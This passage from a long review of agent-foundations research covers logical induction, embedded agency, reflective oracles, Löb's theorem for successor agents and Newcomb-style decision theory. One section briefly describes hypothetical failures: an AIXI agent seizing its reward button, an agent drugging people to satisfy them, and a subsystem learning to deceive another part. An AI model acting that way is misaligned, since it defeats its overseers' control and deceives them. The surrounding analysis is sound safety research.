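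The criterion is a weakened ban on Dutch books. Ramsey and de Finetti required that no bookmaker could profit without limit, however much the bookmaker knew, but Garrabrant and colleagues required this only for bookmakers with a realistic amount of computing time. Hacking and Eells had called for such a weakening, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had argued in 2013 that any account of logical uncertainty needs computational complexity theory.

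### How the algorithm finds its prices

The main theorem is that, for any such list of theorems, a computer program can produce prices that meet this criterion. The program works in four steps.

1. It lists every efficient trader. To do this it pairs each possible program with each possible time limit. If the program returns a valid trading rule within its limit, the trader uses that rule, and otherwise it does nothing that day.
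2. It gives each trader a budget. One copy of the trader can lose at most one dollar, another at most two, and so on. When a copy is about to overspend, the program scales down its orders.
3. It combines the copies into one large trader. The copy of trader number k with a budget of b dollars gets the weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ, so later traders and bigger budgets count for less. All the copies together can lose at most two dollars, which means that their losses cannot cancel the unlimited gains of a successful one. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too.
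4. It searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing, at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n whatever turns out to be true. Over all days those gains add up to no more than one dollar.

The combined trader therefore never exploits the market, and so no efficient trader does.

The program can find such prices only if they exist, which needs proof because the prices and the orders depend on each other. Garrabrant and colleagues define an adjustment that raises the price of whatever the combined trader wants to buy and lowers the price of whatever it wants to sell, keeping every price between zero and one dollar. Because the orders vary continuously with the prices, a theorem from topology, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, guarantees a set of prices that the adjustment leaves unchanged. At those prices, any purchase the trader makes is at one dollar and any sale is at zero, so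 it cannot profit. The program then tries lists of fractions as prices until one comes close enough.

Continuity also deals with a paradox. Consider the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents". At 40 cents it is true and everyone should buy, while at 60 cents it is false and everyone should sell. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would balance the market. When orders must change continuously with the price, they pass through zero somewhere between buying and selling, and the price of such sentences settles extremely close to 50 cents.

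### A distant digit of pi

The criterion forces a reasonable guess even about digits of pi that are too remote to calculate in time. Suppose there is an endless list of claims that particular digits of pi are 7s, and the digits get remote so quickly that no efficient program can calculate the nth one by day n. Suppose also that no efficient method can pick out claims from the list that are true more or less often than one time in ten.

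If new claims kept selling at 15 cents, a trader could profit by selling shares. For every ten it sold, it would collect $1.50 and, on average, pay out $1 when the theorem prover reached those digits. It could limit its risk by having at most one unsettled share at a time, and its profit would still grow forever. If new claims kept selling at 5 cents, the trader would buy instead. Since no efficient trader can exploit a logical inductor, the price of the nth claim on day n must approach 10 cents.

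Each claim keeps that price until the theorem prover reaches its digit, and then the price moves to zero or one dollar. The result also depends on the digits being unpredictable. They appear to be, but Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) write in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* that, as far as they know, nobody has settled whether a shortcut for guessing them exists.

### What Garrabrant and colleagues proved

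Their other results use much the same argument. If the prices lacked some desirable property, an efficient trader could profit from the flaw.

| Property | Meaning | Trader that would profit without it |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | The price of every sentence settles on one value | Buys when the price dips, sells when it rises, and repeats |
| Coherence in the limit | The settled prices obey the laws of probability | Buys proved sentences that still cost less than a dollar |
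| Timely learning | If a fast program generates only theorems, the price of the nth one approaches a dollar by day n, however long its proof | Buys an underpriced theorem, waits for the proof, and repeats |
| Exclusive statements | If exactly one of several statements is true, their prices come to add up to a dollar | Buys or sells one share of each when the total is wrong |
| Open-mindedness | A sentence that the axioms cannot settle ends up strictly between zero and one dollar | Buys another share each time the price halves |

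Timely learning is the most striking of these. The paper compares it to the position of the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who received one unproved formula after another from Srinivasa Ramanujan. After checking enough of them, Hardy could reasonably trust the next one well before he could prove it.

Under the calibration results, about 80% of the sentences priced at around 80 cents turn out to be true, provided that this proportion converges. It can fail to converge when, for example, claims come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and one remote digit of pi per block determines whether all its claims are true or all are false. A price of 50 cents is right for each claim, but near the end of a long block, almost every recent claim has turned out the same way, so even an excellent forecaster's record looks badly calibrated.

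### What the criterion leaves open

All these guarantees concern the long run. A logical inductor whose prices are all set to zero on day 23 is still a logical inductor, because no trader can make unlimited gains from one bad day. The criterion therefore places no limit on how unreasonable the prices can be on any particular day.

There is also no general way to calculate how long to wait. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any threshold below a dollar, and name a day after which the price would stay above the threshold if the sentence is provable. One could then search both for a proof of the sentence and for a day on which its price was too low for a provable sentence. One of the two searches would always succeed, because the price of an unprovable sentence settles below a dollar. Together they would form a mechanical test of whether any sentence is provable, and logicians have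 known since the 1930s that no such test exists. This limit applies to every logical inductor.

The algorithm is also extremely slow because it searches for prices by trial and error. Its inventors called its running time "abysmal" and wrote that they did not intend it for practical use. It cannot be directed at a particular question that matters, such as whether a bridge will hold, and it does not recommend actions. It also does not meet Gaifman's requirement about general laws, as researchers expected from Sawin and Demski's result.

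In 2020, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* still listed some of these gaps as work to do. The theory did not give an upper limit on what a reasoner with a given amount of computing power can achieve, or a usable estimate of how much computation a task needs. A theory that gave both could predict the results of some machine-learning experiments, so researchers would not need to run them.

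### From beliefs to choices

Garrabrant and his co-authors published a short version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), at an established conference on rationality and knowledge. MIRI's later work on the subject was partly interpretation. Demski's "Radical Probabilism" (2020) takes its name from Richard Jeffrey's view that people can rationally revise their probabilities without becoming certain of any new evidence. Demski told MIRI that one could read the essay as merely explaining the older theorem, but that he thought it marked an important shift in perspective. That year Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel also published "Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators", their own approach to approximating answers with limited computation, in the *Journal of Applied Logics*.

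The most substantial successor deals with action. Oesterheld and colleagues explain that an agent can't just use a logical inductor's probabilities to choose the action with the highest expected payoff, because it would also need sensible probabilities for what would happen if it took an action it is not going to take. They start from choices rather than probabilities.

The agent faces a series of decisions and sees only the reward for the option it picks. It has a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and predicts the reward for choosing it. The agent is a "boundedly rational inductive agent" if it meets two conditions. First, the rewards it expects must not exceed the rewards it gets, on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent expects, the agent must keep testing it by choosing the recommended option. The agent may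 continue to reject the hypothesis only if the total shortfall between the predicted and actual rewards in those tests keeps growing.

Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction in each round. The highest-bidding hypothesis determines the action, pays its bid, and receives the reward. Hypotheses that bid more than they earn run out of money. A small allowance, which shrinks over time but never stops, lets every hypothesis bid again later. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it consults. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that some extra time is unavoidable except in trivial cases.

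One example shows why the theory does not assume logical omniscience. A program can take half a dollar for certain, or an offer that pays one dollar if the program's code leads it to choose the half-dollar and nothing otherwise. If a logically omniscient program knew it would take the half-dollar, it would also know the offer was worth a dollar, and would switch. If it knew it would take the offer, it would know the offer was worthless, and would switch back. So no logically omniscient program can always pick the better option here. The inductive agent doesn't have to know its choice in advance, and it learns from experience to take the half-dollar nearly every time.

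The theory still describes behaviour only in the limit, and it often doesn't determine the outcome. When two of these agents play a game, they can settle near any pattern of play that gives each of them more than it could secure alone, so in a prisoner's dilemma they may or may not learn to cooperate. Oesterheld and colleagues don't yet know how to make their agents' beliefs coherent in the way a logical inductor's are, or whether the theory can help anyone build better systems.

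*Math for AI safety* (2026) proposes logical induction to mathematicians as a tool for programs that read each other's code, though it offers no new result on this use. A program that cooperates only when it can prove that its opponent will cooperate must treat every unfinished proof as a failure. A logical inductor could instead assign a probability to "my opponent cooperates" and update it as the proof search continues.

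Mercier and colleagues work on almost the same problem as Garrabrant's team, but their introduction never mentions logical induction. They write that no fully satisfying framework exists for computable probabilities over arithmetic, though Gaifman and Snir's comes close. They want a single computable set of probabilities, whereas a logical inductor produces a new set each day. A formula can define the best set they find, but no program can compute it, and the same is true of the prices a logical inductor eventually settles on. This similarity makes the omission more surprising, although one paper is weak evidence of how well philosophers know logical induction.

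### Fast theorem, slow uptake

The case favours the parent-discipline explanation on the central prediction. The researchers could state their problem precisely, and they took almost every component from an established field: coherence from logic, the Dutch book from probability, the weighted pool of experts from learning theory, and the fixed point from topology. Even the idea of learning through a betting market had a precedent in 2012 work by Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock. The full theorem came only four years after Demski's first procedure.

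Yet most of these tools were decades old. Gaifman's and Solomonoff's papers date from 1964, and by 1967 Hacking was looking for a weaker Dutch book. If having the tools had been enough, someone could have found the theorem much earlier. Finding it may have required a few people with enough time and interest to combine ideas from fields that had little contact. In that case, the supply of researchers mattered as well as the supply of methods.

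The team made this progress without experiments, which counts against a strong form of the feedback explanation. But the older fields gave the team a partial check on whether its work was relevant. Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen requirements for good reasoning about logic, many of which philosophers had proposed long before for their own reasons. They designed the algorithm to meet only two, that it be computable and that no efficient trader could exploit it. It met ten others without being designed to, which makes the definition less likely to be arbitrary. Still, the same team chose which requirements to list and how to formalise them, and several hold only in the limit.

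Intrinsic difficulty is a poor explanation for the theorem, but it fits some of the problems the theorem left open. Nobody can remove the barrier to calculating convergence rates for all sentences, even with an established field to draw on. Researchers might still find useful rates for narrower classes of problem, and Oesterheld and colleagues have shown that a related theory can have a reasonable running time. Logical uncertainty may also have been easier from the start than the field's other problems.

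The slow uptake has several likely causes. Garrabrant and colleagues expected that economists and game theorists could already replace their idealised reasoners with logical inductors. But modellers usually want to know what an agent will do after a given amount of thought, which they can't predict from a theory without convergence rates. For the same reason, experimenters can't use a finite run of guesses to show that a system is not a logical inductor. The 2017 programme and MIRI's secrecy, which both began soon after the theorem appeared, also left the people best placed to develop the idea with less time to work on it publicly. Engineers who wanted to build an agent that acts would also have needed an account of what would happen under choices the agent does not make, which the borrowed tools did not provide.

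## Embedded agency: agents that are part of the world they reason about

Logical uncertainty is one part of a wider problem. An agent in the real world is a physical object with limited memory, which limits its thinking time and complicates its choices, its picture of its surroundings and its trust in its own future behaviour. Demski and Garrabrant (2018) opened a series of essays on this problem with *Embedded Agents*, which identified four areas where nobody yet knew how such an agent works: its decisions, its world models, its successors and its own parts. Logic and probability theory could help with each, but no established field had a ready-made theory of an agent that is part of the world it reasons about.

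### AIXI and the view from outside

In Hutter's AIXI model, the agent sends the environment an action, the environment sends back an observation and a reward, and nothing else passes between them. AIXI predicts the observations and rewards by Solomonoff's method, which gives a program n bits long a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so a ten-bit program counts about a thousand times as much as a twenty-bit one. At each step, AIXI uses the programs that still fit what has happened to compare every possible plan, then takes the first action of the best one.

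With this way of learning, if a program starts with a weight of 2⁻²⁰, the mixture of all the programs will never fall more than 20 bits behind it on the standard logarithmic score, however long the predictions go on. This guarantee holds even if every program in the mixture is wrong about the world.

The guarantees about actions are weaker. As Demski and Garrabrant explain, the existing proofs that AIXI acts well all assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is among those the agent considers. An agent only sees the results of the actions it takes, so it can predict those results very well and still be badly wrong about what other actions would do.

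That assumption fails in a world with two AIXIs. AIXI considers only environments whose probabilities some program can approximate from below, and AIXI's own behaviour doesn't meet that condition. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that an environment containing another AIXI is therefore outside the class the agent considers, so theorems that assume the true environment is in that class no longer apply.

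More modest agents have the same problem as Emmy. They are too small to hold a full model of their world, and the problem is worse because that model would have to include a full model of the agent itself.

Choice is also harder to define for an agent inside the world. An outside agent can treat the world as a function, try each action in it and compare the results, but an inside agent takes only one action, which is itself a fact about the world. If the agent is certain it will not take an action, the usual formula for the probability of an outcome given that action is undefined, because it divides zero by zero. Some agents that reason by proof will even take a five-dollar bill over a ten. People who set such puzzles see the right answer easily, but they have already solved most of the problem by dividing the world, as Demski and Garrabrant note, into an agent and a slot where other agents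 would fit.

### A world too big to model

Bayesian learners begin with a collection of possible worlds and shift their confidence towards those that fit the evidence. If the true world is not in the collection, more evidence may not help. Suppose a learner watches repeated flips of a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads a quarter of the time or three-quarters of the time. Each head triples the odds on "three-quarters" and each tail divides them by three. Since the lead of heads over tails drifts back and forth forever, the learner will keep switching between near-certainty in one hypothesis and near-certainty in the other. It still predicts about as well as the better of the two, but both are wrong. Infra-Bayesianism is one attempt to give better guarantees to learners whose hypotheses leave out the true world.

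The world may also react to the agent's model of it. Demski and Garrabrant describe a mapmaker who has to draw the final route of an unfinished road, while the builders can see the map and intend to build a different route. Any route the mapmaker draws will be wrong, even if the mapmaker knows a great deal about the builders.

Because an embedded agent cannot track every atom, it has to think in terms of larger things such as tables and people, and a better theory may later discard some of them. An engineer in 1780 might have wanted to stop a furnace losing caloric, which many chemists believed to be a fluid that carried heat. When physicists replaced caloric with the motion of molecules, engineers had no trouble restating the goal in the new terms. But nobody has a general rule for how an agent should translate its goals when its theory changes. Demski and Garrabrant call this problem an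 ontological crisis, and remark that everything people value seems to exist only in such high-level models.

The agent must also find itself in the world it is modelling. One proposal gives it three kinds of belief: what it knows by introspection, what it thinks the universe is like, and a "bridging hypothesis" that connects the two. Demski and Garrabrant are not sure this is the right structure, and say it is certainly not how they imagine babies learning. Researchers have not yet agreed on what to prove here, though no theorem blocks their progress.

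### Reflective oracles

Researchers have solved the mapmaker's paradox for one kind of case, where agents with unlimited computing power predict one another. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If both players are programs and each runs the other's code to predict its choice, neither will ever finish. Even if they could finish, no definite prediction could be right, because whichever player was about to lose would switch.

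Game theorists avoid the paradox by letting players randomise. But they list each game's players explicitly, as though players were a special kind of thing. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) wanted a theory in which other players are an ordinary part of the environment, like rocks or clouds.

In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. A *reflective* oracle takes a program, which may itself consult the oracle, and a number p. It must answer yes if the probability that the program outputs 1 is above p, and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle can answer at random.

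That last rule removes the paradox. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether its own chance of outputting 1 is above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, so yes would be wrong. Always answering no would also be wrong, because the program would then always output 1. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program's chance of outputting 1 is exactly one half, and either answer is acceptable.

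An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions. Suppose action 0 earns $20 and action 1 earns $15, and the agent assigns them utilities of 1 and 0.75. The agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2, where u₀ and u₁ are the utilities of the two actions, and asks the oracle whether that probability is above one half. Here it is 0.375, so the oracle answers no and the agent takes action 0. The method also works if the environment contains other agents that use it. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player would do better by changing strategy alone, and that every Nash equilibrium of a game corresponds to some reflective oracle.

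Fallenstein and colleagues argued that these ideal agents could help researchers separate the problems caused by limited thinking from those caused by the lack of a clean boundary between agent and world. But the agents still know every consequence of their beliefs. They also start with a program that gives the outcome of each action, including those they will reject, so the theory takes for granted the hardest part of choosing from inside the world. Fallenstein and colleagues left for future work a version of AIXI's learning method that could predict a world containing itself.

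Researchers have since studied the learning question. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) constructs a set of strategies broad enough that each player can give some probability to what the others will actually do, which lets players who learn from experience end up near an equilibrium. Some reflective oracles are "limit-computable", meaning a program can keep revising its guess at each answer until the guess stops changing, though the program may never be able to tell that the guess is final. But every player must consult the same oracle, an assumption which the paper describes as hard to justify.

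### Why an agent cannot vouch for its own proofs

An agent that builds a smarter successor has to trust it without predicting its every move, because if the agent could do that, it would hardly need the successor. Researchers call this problem Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces it as the task of making sure an agent reasons reliably about its future versions. Someone planning a drive to an unfamiliar city relies on the same kind of trust when they choose a route in advance and leave each turn of the wheel to their later self.

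For agents that act on proofs, a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 is an obstacle to solving the problem. The theorem applies to any proof system rich enough to describe its own proofs, and to any statement, such as "the bridge is safe". If the system can prove "if this system can prove the bridge is safe, then the bridge is safe", it can already prove that the bridge is safe.

The proof relies on a sentence, L, that refers to itself: "If L is provable, the bridge is safe." Suppose L has a proof. Then the system can also prove that L is provable, since checking a proof is mechanical, and from these two results it can prove that the bridge is safe. By assumption, the system accepts that if it can prove the bridge is safe, the bridge is safe. It can therefore conclude that if L is provable, the bridge is safe. This is L itself, so the system has proved L, and it can now prove that the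 bridge is safe without using any information about the bridge.

The theorem prevents an agent from approving a successor that reasons as it does:

1. An agent wants to build a successor. Both use the same proof system and take an action only after proving that it is safe.
2. Before switching the successor on, the agent must prove that everything the successor does will be safe.
3. From the successor's code, the agent can show that the successor will act only on a proof of safety.
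4. To get from "there is a proof that this action is safe" to "this action is safe", the agent needs to know that such proofs are reliable. It can't foresee which actions the successor will choose, so it needs this for every possible action.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system can establish this for an action only if it can already prove that action safe. If it could do so for every action, it would prove that every action is safe, including the disastrous ones.

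This is the Löbian obstacle. The agent can check a finished proof about a single action, but it can't give its successor blanket permission to act. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that the agent can't even affirm that its own reasoning is sound.

The obstacle also affects the standard logics of knowledge and belief. Most logics of knowledge include the rule that whatever someone knows is true. If the logic also allows sentences that refer to themselves, Löb's theorem and this rule together imply that the person knows everything, including false statements. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several widely used systems become inconsistent in this way, and argues that most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy rest on one of them. Researchers therefore could not simply borrow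 a working theory of reflective agents from those fields.

### Partial ways round

The simplest workaround is to give the successor a weaker proof system. An agent can consistently assume that everything a weaker system proves is true, so it can approve a successor that uses one. But that successor must then give its own successor an even weaker system. If the first agent starts with ten such assumptions and each handover uses up one, the eleventh handover fails.

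In their 2013 paper on tiling agents, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found two ways to continue the sequence forever, with each agent able to justify the next and none falling below a chosen level of proving power. But Demski and Garrabrant say the results in this area cover only limited kinds of decision-maker, such as one that accepts the first option that is good enough.

An agent that trusts its future selves without a reason faces the opposite problem. Suppose it has to press a button at some point, and any day will do. Today it reasons that tomorrow's self will make sure the button gets pressed, so it can wait. Tomorrow's self reasons the same way, and the agent never presses the button. Demski and Garrabrant call this the procrastination paradox. An acceptable theory would have to allow enough trust to avoid the Löbian obstacle but not so much that the agent puts things off forever.

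Other proposals change the problem. *Löb-Safe Logics* offers two logics of knowledge and belief that give up enough of the usual rules to stay consistent. *Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests that a self-modifying machine might have to leave parts of its own code unchanged. In computer science, Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes that self-modifying programs should attach a proof to each change. This resembles the easy case, checking one finished proof at a time, but changing the proof checker itself would presumably bring back the hard case.

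Some critics doubt that the obstacle matters. Wentworth thinks self-reference was the wrong place to start. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that AI has succeeded by moving from logic to statistics, and that an agent's proofs about the world are no more reliable than statistical estimates because they depend on arbitrary starting probabilities. A defender of proof could reply that small risks add up when an agent rewrites itself many times. If each of a billion changes had a one-in-a-million chance of introducing a harmful error, the agent would end up with about a thousand of them. This reply works only if the agent's proofs start from correct assumptions about the world, which the objection questions.

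Engineers who build self-improving systems test them instead. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues describe coding agents that edit their own code. Designers keep the versions that score best on programming benchmarks. The researchers found that an agent's score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be, so it is hard to know which successor to trust even with plenty of feedback.

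### Goals that survive the handover

A successor that reasons well may still pursue the wrong thing. Demski and Garrabrant connect this to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stands for once people optimise it. They describe four ways this can happen, all of which could affect a basketball coach who picks players by height. The tallest applicants will disappoint on average, because height is only loosely linked to skill. The tallest person in the world may have a medical condition that makes running difficult. Thick soles add height without adding skill. And applicants who hear about the rule may find ways to fake their height. These failures tend to appear one after another as optimisation gets stronger, so an agent that has handled the mild ones may still be unprepared for the rest.

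Jessica Taylor's "quantilizer" limits the damage by optimising less. It starts with a source of plans that are reasonably safe on average and picks at random from those that look best. If the source's plans are overrated by at most one point on average, choosing from the top tenth keeps the expected overestimate to at most ten points, and choosing from the top hundredth keeps it to at most a hundred. But somebody has to supply the trusted source and estimate its error. A quantilizer also has no particular reason to build successors that are quantilizers too, so this protection may be lost as soon as it builds one.

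The agent may also interfere with the source of its goals. If AIXI's programmers reward it by pressing a button, its best strategy is to seize the button. Daniel Dewey proposed that the agent judge each plan by its present goals. Seizing the button then looks like a bad plan because it does nothing for those goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) supports this approach with a theorem that, for suitably defined values, every optimal plan leaves the agent essentially unmodified. Earlier work had shown only that one such plan exists. Demski and Garrabrant agree that Dewey's change removes the original problem, but someone still has to specify the goals. If the goal is to satisfy people, the agent might give them a drug that makes them want only the drug.

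The same problem can arise inside a single agent. One part of a house-building system might have building stairs as its only goal. If one part forms beliefs and another uses those beliefs to measure its own success, the second may learn to deceive the first. Designers can try to give every part a goal that serves the whole. But they often find solutions by searching through huge numbers of programs, and the program they select may pursue a goal that resembles the intended one only in the cases they checked. Demski and Garrabrant treat this as a problem for any agent that has to break its thinking into parts.

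### Drawing the line between agent and world

Garrabrant's later work started from the boundary between agent and environment. A Cartesian frame consists of a set of actions A, a set of possible environments E, and a rule that gives the outcome of each combination. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) uses the example of a driver choosing a road, with numbers for how much she likes each outcome. At first she knows of only the seaside road and the highway, and later she discovers the country road.

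| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Country road | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The theory's main tool, the morphism, compares two frames. It matches each action in the first frame to an action in the second, and each environment in the second to one in the first, so that the outcomes agree. A morphism runs from the driver's original two-road frame to the three-road frame, because each old road matches itself in any weather. No morphism runs the other way, because neither old road ever gives her a 6. Garrabrant and colleagues use the same mathematics to describe a sales department as an agent within a company, and someone who has made a promise as a more restricted version of their earlier self.

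The frames turned out to be Chu spaces, which mathematicians already studied, so the theory could use existing concepts. But the definition fits equally well if we swap the rows and columns, which makes the weather an agent that chooses between rain, cloud and sun, and the driver its environment. Garrabrant and colleagues assume that agents are free to choose, so they can compare different ways of dividing the world into agent and environment without explaining why a driver is an agent and the weather is not.

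Finite factored sets concern time. A factored set is one whose members we can describe by independent features. A pack of cards is an example, because each combination of suit and rank picks out exactly one card. In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021), Garrabrant treats one fact as earlier than another if the features that determine the first are some, but not all, of the features that determine the second.

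Suppose a noisy line carries more ones than zeros and flips one bit in ten at random. We have a record of the bits at both ends but don't know which end was the sender. The bits at one end are independent of whether a flip occurred, but those at the other end are not, because a zero there is more likely than a one to be the result of a flip. The natural features are therefore the bit at the first end and the flip. Together they determine the bit at the other end, so the bit at the first end came earlier. Judea Pearl's method for inferring causes, which inspired Garrabrant's, could not find the direction from the two bits alone. Garrabrant's main theorem is that two facts have no features in common, even once we take other facts into account, exactly when they are independent under every probability distribution that suits the factored set.

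The 2021 theory covers only finite sets. Garrabrant and several co-authors later developed it into factored space models, which can relate descriptions at different levels, such as the pixels of an image and the objects it shows. This is relevant to the problem of high-level models. But a theory of which facts come first still doesn't identify which facts belong to an agent.

### Limits on self-reference and missing definitions

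Some of these difficulties are theorems, and others remain because nobody has found the right definition. Most parts of the problem contain both.

| Part of the problem | What researchers have proved | What they still have to define |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting other reasoners | No ordinary program can correctly predict every program that may react to its prediction | How separate agents could come to share one oracle |
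| Learning about a large world | A Bayesian learner can swing between hypotheses forever if none is true | What a learner should believe when all its hypotheses are false |
| Trusting a successor | A consistent proof system cannot endorse everything it proves | What counts as a good reason for trust, short of proof |
| Choosing an action | Some proof-based agents provably make the worse choice | What would have happened under an action the agent rejects |
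| Finding the agent | No comparable theorem | Which parts of the world make up an agent |

The theorems are the best evidence so far for intrinsic difficulty, because more researchers or experiments could not overturn them. But they rule out less than they may seem to. Löb's theorem rules out only one way of justifying trust. People trust their future selves every day without proving that their reasoning is sound.

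The parent-discipline explanation fits the evidence where an old field could state the problem exactly. Logic supplied both the Löbian obstacle and the means to describe it, and within two years of the tiling paper, Fallenstein and colleagues used a fixed-point theorem to show that reflective oracles exist. Progress then slowed. An undated reference page, *Vingean reflection*, describes the theory of tiling agents as the main line of research "trying to slowly get started" on the subject. If *Löb-Safe Logics* is right that the established fields' models fail for reflective agents, those fields were not ahead either. The intrinsic-difficulty explanation predicts this, though people in those fields may never have tried to model such agents.

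No field supplied an agreed definition of an embedded agent, and researchers still propose different ones. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring offered a formal account in 2012, but Demski and Garrabrant object that it relies on an imaginary designer outside the universe who chooses which agent to put in it. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) defines an embedded agent as an automaton inside a larger computation and proves that the number of its internal states limits what it can do. Under certain conditions, the rest of the world looks to the automaton like a standard decision problem with incomplete information. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) requires an agent's sensors, actuators and decision rule to be part of the environment's state, so that the world can change how the agent sees and acts.

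These definitions suit different purposes and may all be useful, but the field has no agreed way to choose between them, as the feedback explanation predicts.

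## Decision theory: half a century of philosophy behind it

When MIRI published its own theory of rational choice in 2017, philosophers had been arguing about the subject for almost fifty years. They had journals, specialists and a shared set of test cases. If borrowing from a mature field speeds up research, this part of agent foundations should have moved quickly.

### Newcomb's problem

Much of the argument goes back to a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A woman stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already guessed her choice, and nothing she does now can change what is inside the boxes. The predictor put the million in box B only if the guess was that she would take box B alone.

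*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) compares three theories of how to make the choice. In all three, for each act, the woman multiplies the value of every possible outcome by how likely it would be if she chose that act, then adds up the results. She picks the act with the highest total. The theories differ over what that "if" means. In the table, p is the chance that box B is full.

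| Theory | What the woman asks | Value of one box | Value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | What should I expect if I learn that I did this? | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Causal | What would this act bring about? | $1,000,000 × p | $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 |
| Functional | What would happen if my way of deciding led to this? | $990,000 | $11,000 |

An evidential theorist treats her own choice as evidence about what the predictor foresaw. If she takes one box, there is a 99% chance that the predictor foresaw it, so she expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If she takes both, she expects 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. She therefore takes one box and usually gets the $1,000,000.

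A causal theorist points out that her choice can't affect p, so taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever p is. But the predictor can follow this reasoning too, so p for her is about 0.01, and she usually leaves with only $1,000.

A functional theorist asks what would follow if her decision procedure, the reasoning she is going through now, had one output or the other. The predictor's forecast comes from a model of that reasoning, so when she imagines a different choice, she also imagines a different forecast. She gets the same figures as the evidential theorist and also takes one box.

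The evidential and functional theories give different answers to the smoking lesion problem, which Brian Skyrms described in 1980. In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and usually gives them lung cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the person choosing, and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. The evidential theorist refuses to smoke because smoking would be a sign that she has the lesion. The causal and functional theorists smoke because abstaining would not remove the lesion.

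Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that nobody could consistently take one box and also smoke. In both problems, something the agent can't affect determines the main outcome, which is the million in one and cancer in the other. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a predictor reasons about what the agent will decide and a lesion does not. They also point out that even a causal theorist would commit to taking one box if she could do so before the predictor makes its forecast, but she would see no point in committing not to smoke.

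### A disagreement that has lasted

By the early 1980s philosophers had developed most of the main positions. David Lewis had shown that Newcomb's problem has the same structure as a prisoner's dilemma between two people who think alike. Richard Jeffrey and Ellery Eells had found versions of the evidential theory that permit smoking, though these versions also lead to taking both boxes. James Joyce later made the causal theory more mathematically rigorous, and Arif Ahmed has defended the evidential one. The theories became more precise, but their supporters still disagreed.

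The PhilPapers survey, a poll of professional philosophers, asked about Newcomb's problem in 2009 and again in 2020. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a forum post, separately reports the 2020 answers from the kinds of departments that took part in 2009. The raw percentages are hard to compare because the 2009 figures include people who skipped the question or didn't know the problem, and the 2020 figures don't. The last column avoids this by counting only people who chose a side.

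| Group | One box | Two boxes | Two-boxers among those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers, 2009 (931) | 21% | 31% | 60% |
| Philosophers, 2020, comparable departments (470) | 28% | 43% | 61% |
| Philosophers, 2020, all (1,071) | 31% | 39% | 56% |
| Decision theorists, 2009 (31) | 26% | 61% | 70% |
| Decision theorists, 2020, comparable departments (22) | 23% | 73% | 76% |
| Decision theorists, 2020, all (48) | 21% | 73% | 78% |

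The balance among philosophers in general barely changed in eleven years. The specialists may have moved a little towards two boxes, but in groups this small two or three people could account for the shift. Specialists agree with one another more than other philosophers do, but they favour taking both boxes, the answer MIRI rejects. The forum post calls them "astonishingly wrong". In a 2012 survey of LessWrong readers, 61% took one box and only 7% took both.

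So the two communities lean heavily in opposite directions. This could be because one has found the better argument, or because people join the community whose intuitions they already share or pick up its view when they arrive.

### Choosing for every copy at once

MIRI's first contribution was the idea that an agent should choose as if she were determining the output of a computation. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If both work properly, both will add 6,288 and 1,048 to get 7,336, although neither affects the other. In the same way, an agent who faces a psychological twin in a prisoner's dilemma can treat the two choices as one. If both cooperate they get $1,000,000 each, and if both defect they get $1,000 each, so she cooperates. Yudkowsky and Soares name several philosophers who had explored similar ideas, including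 David Gauthier and Wolfgang Spohn, but claim to have found a single rule that covers all these cases.

The second contribution was updateless choice, which Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong in 2009. Derek Parfit's hitchhiker illustrates the problem it addresses. A man is dying in the desert. A driver will take him to the city only if he will pay her $1,000 when they arrive, and she can detect a lie 99% of the time. Once he is safe, he gains nothing by paying, so a causal or evidential theorist in his place would refuse. The driver foresees this and leaves the theorist in the desert.

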